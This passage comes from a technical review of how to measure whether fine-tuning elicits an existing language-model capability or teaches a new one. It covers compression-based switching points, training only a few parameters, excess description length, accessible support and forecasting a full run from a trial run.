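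Training never included prompts that had the target without the spurious feature, and results on these prompts were mixed. More evidence helped in the rating task but not in most of the others. The models may have learned a separate response to each kind of prompt they had seen without learning that the response should depend on the target. In the space-counting task, the model also began to do badly on prompts with both features once contradicting examples became common, perhaps because it had learned to always write something negative.

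Cruz and colleagues excluded runs in which the model failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature. Developers would discard such runs too, but excluding them may make the relationship look cleaner than it is in reinforcement learning generally.

### What it costs to use a harder feature

Lovering and colleagues showed that extractability and evidence both matter, without giving a formula for how they trade off. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, supply one by treating learning as compression. A learner that has to transmit the labels of N examples can choose among several rules for predicting them. Each choice has a total cost of

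total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × average bits per label when using it

The first term is fixed, while the second grows with the amount of data. A simple shortcut is cheap to describe but makes mistakes, and each mistake costs bits. A more complex rule costs more at the start and less per label. The learner should switch to the complex rule when N passes

N* = (difference in the cost of describing the rules) / (difference in bits per label)

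Suppose the shortcut takes 50 bits to describe, and the target rule takes 500 bits and is always right. If the shortcut is wrong on a random 10% of the examples, correcting its errors takes 0.47 bits per label, so the switch comes after 450/0.47, or about 960 examples. The next table repeats the calculation for a shortcut that is wrong less often, and for a target rule that takes fewer bits to describe.

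| Share of examples on which the shortcut is wrong | Examples needed if the target rule costs 500 bits | Examples needed if it costs 150 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 960 | 210 |
| 1% | 5,570 | 1,240 |
| 0% | never switches | never switches |

In this account, evidence against the shortcut increases the number of bits needed to use it, and extractability reduces the number needed to describe the target rule. If the target rule took fewer than 50 bits to describe, the learner would prefer it from the start, even with no contradicting examples. Lovering and colleagues observed this in the pairs where the rule was easier to extract than the cue.

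Marty and colleagues tested the formula on images of handwritten digits. The networks had to tell small digits from large ones, and the digit's colour was a shortcut that often gave the right answer. The researchers estimated the description length of each rule with a version of the online code, training networks on data in which only one feature was informative. They then trained new networks on datasets of different sizes and recorded the size at which the networks switched from relying mainly on one feature to relying mainly on another. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The networks switched gradually, whereas the formula predicts a sudden change.

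More data sometimes favoured the wrong feature. In another set of experiments, each image carried a watermark that predicted the label better than the digit did, but the network could use it only by memorizing many patterns. The networks relied on the digit when they had a moderate amount of data. With more data, they learned the watermarks and relied on those instead, even though the watermarks would not predict the label in images from a new source.

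All these networks started from random weights. Pretraining comes up only in the discussion, where Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has already absorbed much of the structure in the data, so complex rules have shorter descriptions. The right-hand column of the table shows what that would mean for fine-tuning, but the study did not test it. The formula predicts which rule a network will learn, but not how the network changes internally. A target rule with a short description could correspond to a small addition, a strengthened circuit or new connections.

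### The measures in use

The next table shows how each main experiment measured strength. If a study was not about the base model's strength, the table gives the closest measure.

| Experiment | Measure of strength | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, letter counting | Share of pretraining examples that count b's, and base accuracy | The strength of the neighbouring a-counter, which stayed near 100% |
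| Prakash and colleagues, objects in boxes | Accuracy (66%) | Ability that other heads suppress in the base model |
| *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, names | Logit difference (3.55) | Performance on sentences of a different form |
| Gupta and colleagues, misleading hints | Share of right answers that a hint changes | The effect of prompt format, which can move the figure from 75% to 0% |
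| Wang and colleagues, arithmetic | Accuracy (10% to 47%) | Whether errors come from the calculation or from an unfamiliar format |
| Chen and colleagues, strong and weak tasks | Accuracy | Skill that the answer format may hide when accuracy is near zero |
| Lippl and Lindsey, diagonal networks | Pretrained coefficient | Skills spread over many layers and components |
| Bruijns and colleagues, copying | Accuracy above 90% on both tasks | Whether the two tasks share a circuit |
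| Sun and colleagues, surprising texts | Probability of the keyword before training | The mechanism behind the spread |
| Merullo and colleagues, facts | Number of co-occurrences in pretraining | Skills that have no words to count, and the order of the data |
| Lovering and colleagues, grammar | Code length of the spurious feature divided by that of the target | Neighbouring features that nobody has identified |
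| Cruz and colleagues, film reviews | The same ratio | Interactions among several competing features |
| Marty and colleagues, digits | Bits needed to describe each rule | The effect of pretraining, since the networks started from random weights |

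## Measuring strength by how much training is needed

Accuracy, pretraining frequency and extractability describe the base model as it stands. A researcher can also measure how much training the model needs to do the task well. If a few examples or a tiny change to the weights are enough, the model probably had the capability already. Jain and colleagues relied on this reasoning when they measured how quickly their fine-tuned models went back to counting a's. Researchers call fine-tuning elicitation when it surfaces a capability the model already has, and teaching when it adds a new one.

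The amount of training needed is a better measure than accuracy when a model fails only because the answer format is unfamiliar, since a few examples can teach it the format. Deciding what to count is harder. Researchers have counted trained parameters, training examples and bits of information, and a capability can look strong by one count and weak by another.

### Training a handful of parameters

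*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a NeurIPS paper from 2025, restricts fine-tuning to a small number of parameters chosen at random. It compares the result with two reference points, the untrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning:

gap recovered = (score with few trained parameters − untrained score) / (score after full fine-tuning − untrained score)

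If a model scores 40% before fine-tuning and 80% after full fine-tuning, a version with fewer trained parameters that scores 60% has recovered half of the gap. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A rank-2 LoRA update to one large weight matrix has about 49,000 parameters. A logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off, fits the relationship between the number of parameters and the share recovered. The pattern held across task formats, subject areas, and model sizes and families, including reasoning models, and when models had more computation to spend on each answer.

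The counts are upper bounds, because a better choice might need fewer parameters. Their significance also depends on the size of the gap. Recovering half of a two-point gap is much less impressive than recovering half of a 40-point gap, but the formula treats them the same.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, pushed the count lower still. Their method, TinyLoRA, adds an update to each weight matrix W:

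W′ = W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ) Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the directions in which W already acts most strongly, and the P matrices are random. All of these stay frozen, and training sets only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which can be the same for every matrix in the model. The update can therefore only recombine a few of the directions in which W already acts strongly.

Training 13 parameters (208 bits) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, from 76% to 91%. Training 120 raised it to 95%. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed, and that training only changed its style, for instance by making its answers longer. Their second set of experiments supports this. In those, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after training 13 parameters. The 88.2% comes from another group's evaluation, so much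 of the 15-point gain in the first experiments may come from the prompt and the answer format.

The number of parameters needed depended on the training method as well as the base model. The 91% came from reinforcement learning with a reward for each right answer. Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra information in written solutions. A reward carries at most one bit per attempt, all of it about success, but a model trained on written solutions must also learn wording that has nothing to do with getting the answer right.

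The table uses their results on six maths benchmarks after reinforcement learning on harder problems. The last two columns give the share of the gap recovered.

| Model | Average score, untrained | Average score, full fine-tuning | 196–252 trained parameters | 392–504 trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7% | 48.0% | 80% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3% | 55.2% | 87% | 95% |
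| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2% | 59.5% | 29% | 70% |

The two 7-billion-parameter models start about three points apart, so their maths skill looks about equal when judged by accuracy. Yet 196 parameters recover 87% of the gap in one and 29% in the other. Some of this difference may be noise, since two of the benchmarks have only a few dozen questions.

In general, larger models needed fewer parameters. This agrees with *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, which found that 29 worked examples bring out reasoning in a 32-billion-parameter model but do little for smaller ones. Qwen models also needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama models. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have been pretrained on similar problems. If so, the amount of training needed would agree with how often the models saw such problems in pretraining.

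Comparing adapters by parameter count can also mislead, because at the same learning rate a larger adapter moves the weights further at each step. In TinyLoRA the distance grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so 1,300 parameters move the weights ten times as far per step as 13 do. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates for each size and kept the best. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) instead sets the rate so that adapters of every size move at the same speed.

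### Counting bits

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, count information. Excess description length (EDL) is the number of bits of generalizable information that a model absorbs from its fine-tuning data. A researcher computes it as follows:

1. Show the model the first example and record its loss, −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer, before it trains on that example.
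2. Train on the example, and repeat with the next one, each time recording the loss before training.
3. Add up the losses over one pass through all n examples.
4. Finish the training, which may take further passes, and measure the average loss on new test examples.
5. Multiply the test loss by n and subtract it from the sum.

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × (final test loss)

The sum is the same kind of online code that Voita and Titov used for probes, except that the whole model learns instead of a small classifier. Subtracting the bits that the trained model would still need to encode new answers leaves the information that training has turned into better predictions.

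Suppose two models start with a loss of 2 bits per example, which means they give the right answer a probability of one in four. Both end at 0.1 bits, a probability of about 93%. Model A's loss drops after 10 examples and model B's after 1,000. With a dataset of 5,000 examples, the calculation is

- model A: 10 × 2 + 4,990 × 0.1 − 5,000 × 0.1 = 19 bits
- model B: 1,000 × 2 + 4,000 × 0.1 − 5,000 × 0.1 = 1,900 bits

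The two models are indistinguishable before and after training, yet B absorbed a hundred times as much. If the loss fell steadily instead of all at once, both figures would be about half as large, and their ratio would stay the same.

EDL depends on the number of examples. With only 500, model B would finish with a test loss of 2 bits, and its EDL would be 500 × 2 − 500 × 2 = 0. A model that had a loss of 0.1 bits from the start would also have an EDL of 0. A low EDL can therefore mean that the model already knew everything, in which case the final test loss is 0.1 bits, or that it learned nothing, in which case the loss is 2 bits. Randomly assigned labels are a useful control. They also give an EDL near zero, however long the model trains, because nothing in them carries over to new examples.

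EDL also depends on the training procedure, as Donoway and colleagues stress. At a tenth of the learning rate, model A might need about 100 examples instead of 10, and its EDL would rise to about 190 bits with no change in the base model. Training far past overfitting can even make EDL negative. Comparisons between capabilities are therefore fair only if both use the same training procedure. The learning rate also determined whether some of Jain and colleagues' models used a shortcut or really counted.

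A single example can be enough because it may show the model which of several things to do. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses. If a model considers eight readings of a task equally likely, and each leads to a different answer, one example provides 3 bits of information and removes all the uncertainty. The model might have needed millions of examples in pretraining to learn the skill that the chosen reading requires.

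### Elicitation and teaching as the dataset grows

Donoway and colleagues propose distinguishing elicitation from teaching by measuring how EDL per example changes with dataset size. If the capability is latent, the first few examples elicit it and the rest add almost nothing, so EDL per example keeps falling. If the model has to learn many separate parts of a task, early examples help little with new questions, because most of those questions involve parts it has not yet seen. EDL per example then rises until the model has covered most of the parts.

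Their model for teaching borrows from the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to collect every coupon in a set. With K separate facts, each of which the model knows after one example, and a saving of Δ bits per example on a known fact,

expected EDL = K × Δ × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)]

The table compares model A with a model that has to learn 100 facts. Both go from 2 bits to 0.1, so Δ is 1.9.

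| Examples in the dataset | Bits per example, model A | Bits per example, 100 facts to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.90 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

The right-hand column peaks at about 1.8 examples per fact. Model A's figure would also rise at first if the table began with fewer than 10 examples, because its loss has not yet dropped at those sizes. The two patterns peak at different points, and a researcher whose smallest dataset is already past the peak will see only the decline. Learning the answer format also produces a quick early gain, even when the model is learning the task itself from nothing, so Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the words that contain the answer.

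*Bits That Count*, a 2026 ICML paper, tests these predictions on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In their preview of these experiments, Donoway and colleagues list Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a model trained on the children's stories in TinyStories. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits in one example were enough to reach a large share of the model's best performance. The information per example fell steadily for elicitation but at first rose for teaching.

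The researchers also taught models a related skill, such as multiplication written with operators, before measuring EDL on the target task. This turned a teaching task into an elicitation task. The information needed fell by a factor of about 10 to 100, and the per-example figure fell as the dataset grew instead of rising. Correlations between a model's prior knowledge and its EDL could reflect other differences between tasks, such as answer length, but this experiment kept the task the same and changed only the model's preparation. That makes it the closest equivalent in real language models to Jain and colleagues' design, which sets a skill's strength in advance.

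The intervention supports the claim that strength before fine-tuning affects how much the model then has to learn. Whether the early training strengthened the target capability or a neighbouring one depends on where one draws the line between the tasks, and EDL does not help draw it. A model could need few bits either because it reuses multiplication properly or because it exploits a coincidence in the data.

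*Bits That Count* also uses EDL to predict that LoRA will fall behind full fine-tuning when the information per trained parameter exceeds a limit. Donoway and colleagues put this limit at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and above 1 bit for teaching. In the worked example, model A's 19 bits would then need between 190 and 1,900 parameters, and model B's 1,900 bits would need 1,900 or fewer. The hundredfold difference in bits could become a small difference in parameters, or none. If these limits hold generally, counting parameters separates elicitation from teaching much less sharply than counting bits. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities* presents its parameter curve only as a potential way to make that distinction.

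### Making a behaviour likelier or bringing it within reach

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw the same line by looking at what the base model can already produce. They borrow the mathematics of free energy from physics, where a system balances low energy against disorder. In their version, training balances reward against staying close to the base model. If p₀(y|x) is the probability that the base model gives response y to prompt x, the best compromise is

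q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) × exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z

where R is the reward, β sets the penalty for moving away from the base model, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Fine-tuning on example answers fits the same form if one treats a response as rewarded to the extent that it is more common in the examples than in the base model's output. Training then multiplies probabilities that are already there, and a response with p₀ = 0 stays at zero whatever the reward.

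Multiplying can still have large effects. Suppose the base model gives a right answer once in 1,000 attempts and the same wrong answer otherwise, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The right answer's share rises to about 13% with β = 0.2 and about 96% with β = 0.1. A benchmark would show a large gain in ability, but the model could already produce the answer, and Li and Liu call this elicitation.

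Because a language model gives almost every sequence of words some tiny probability, p₀ > 0 is too weak a condition for having a capability. Li and Liu replace it with accessible support, the set of behaviours that a model can produce in practice with a limited budget for sampling and search. They distinguish four situations:

- The base model already produces the behaviour regularly, and training makes it stable. Many cases of instruction following and format control belong here.
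- The behaviour is rare but turns up in a large number of samples, and training makes it common.
- The behaviour requires a chain of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling does not complete. Reaching it takes search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps.
- The behaviour is out of reach, and training has nothing to work on until new information comes in.

Training within the first two is elicitation. Creation, which corresponds to teaching, brings new behaviours within reach. Li and Liu argue that both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can do this, depending on where the example answers or attempts come from.

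This account differs from EDL mainly in when it measures strength. EDL measures what the model absorbs during training, whereas accessible support is a property of the base model, so a researcher can sample from the model before any fine-tuning. Accessible support also covers reinforcement learning, which Donoway and colleagues leave for later work. Its weakness is that it produces no number. Li and Liu describe it as a diagnostic concept without a unique estimator, and what counts as accessible depends on the prompt, the sampling method and the budget. For example, a behaviour with a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in each sample has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples, but will probably not appear in 100.

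The two accounts can also give different results for the same capability. A model that guesses on four-option questions is right a quarter of the time, so sampling makes the capability look easy to elicit, but teaching the model the subject could take thousands of bits. Sampling is a better test when a lucky success is nearly impossible, as with a long proof or a working program. Sampling can also make a capability look too weak. If the base model misreads the prompt, it may never produce the right kind of answer in any number of samples, even though one example would be enough to correct it.

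### Predicting the full run from a trial run

One objection to all measures of this kind is that they are circular. EDL depends on the final test loss, which is known only after training. A researcher must therefore elicit the capability before a result of 19 bits can show that it was easy to elicit. The measure becomes a forecast if a short trial run, or no run at all, gives nearly the same information. Donoway and colleagues list as an open question whether early EDL can predict the best performance a model will reach.

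Outside the work on EDL, there is evidence that short trial runs do predict final performance. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) gave each planned fine-tuning run a short standardized trial, then trained a predictor on measurements from the trial and a description of the dataset. On more than 1,300 runs with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the predictor forecast final performance better than extrapolating from the early part of the run. All the runs used one base model, so the predictor learned which data and settings work well for that model, and the study does not compare a strong version of a skill with a weak one.

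*Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) presents a method that uses a small number of labelled examples, and no fine-tuning, to estimate how many such examples the model would need to reach a given performance. This would avoid the circularity altogether, since one could estimate the training needed from the base model.

Chen and colleagues come closest to predicting the mechanism. They tested three ways of choosing which neurons to train in Mistral-7B: the ranking in the base model, the ranking right after the trial run on 1% of the data, and the extrapolated forecast.

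| Neurons chosen from | Accuracy on Boolean logic | Accuracy on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| The base model | 87.5% | 55.8% |
| The model after the trial run | 92.8% | 87.2% |
| The extrapolated forecast | 98.5% | 98.8% |

The trial run improved the forecasts a lot, even though it barely changed the weights. A run on 1% of the data led to better forecasts than a run on 10%, but runs on one or two examples gave erratic ones. The two rankings without extrapolation became much less useful as the arithmetic got harder, with numbers of up to seven digits or calculations of up to six steps. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the larger weight changes that hard tasks require. If they are right, a trial run without extrapolation is a good guide only for strong capabilities, and developers would most want a forecast for weak ones.

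Better forecasting would not resolve another part of the objection. If strength means that little training is needed, and a wrapper-like outcome means that training changed little, then strength will predict the outcome almost by definition. The prediction is informative only if the outcome is defined by something that the amount of training does not already capture, such as whether the base model's circuit still performs the task.

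### Few bits and the same circuit

A small amount of training does not establish that. Donoway and colleagues state that EDL measures how much prediction improves, not how the model achieves the improvement, and that models with similar EDL may have very different internal representations.

The letter-counting shortcut illustrates the problem. Learning to add one to an existing count of a's is a small adjustment, so it would probably take few bits. EDL takes its test examples from the same distribution as the training data, so if every string there has the planted pattern, the shortcut always works. Fine-tuning would then seem to have elicited a strong b-counter, although the model had only wrapped its a-counter. Also measuring the final loss on strings without the pattern would expose the shortcut, provided the researcher knows the pattern.

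Counting parameters has a similar gap, because success with few parameters is little evidence about whether the existing circuit produced the improvement. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compared fine-tuning only the 30% of weights that circuit analysis ranked highest with fine-tuning a random 30%. Over 16 combinations of circuit-finding method and model, the average difference in accuracy was −0.001. Both kinds of restricted training also preserved general language ability better than full fine-tuning did, so the benefit came from limiting how many weights could change, regardless of which ones. The experiments with 10 or 100 parameters trained a smaller share of the weights, but they also chose their parameters at random.

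No published study appears to both measure EDL and compare circuits on the same fine-tuning run. Chen and colleagues did not count bits, but they linked a trial run to the circuit after fine-tuning and found that circuits built from their forecast resembled the final circuit more closely than circuits from the base model or the trial model did. *Bits That Count* counts bits while varying the model's prior knowledge, and infers elicitation from how the bits scale.

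The pre-teaching experiment would be a good way to study training needed and mechanism together. Researchers could give copies of one model different amounts of early practice at multiplication, estimate from a short trial how many bits each copy needs for the target task, and fine-tune all of them in the same way. They could then run each copy's original circuit inside its fine-tuned version to test whether fine-tuning had reused it. If the copies that needed the fewest bits also kept the most of their original circuits, on test data that rule out a shortcut, the training needed would predict both the mechanism and the effort.
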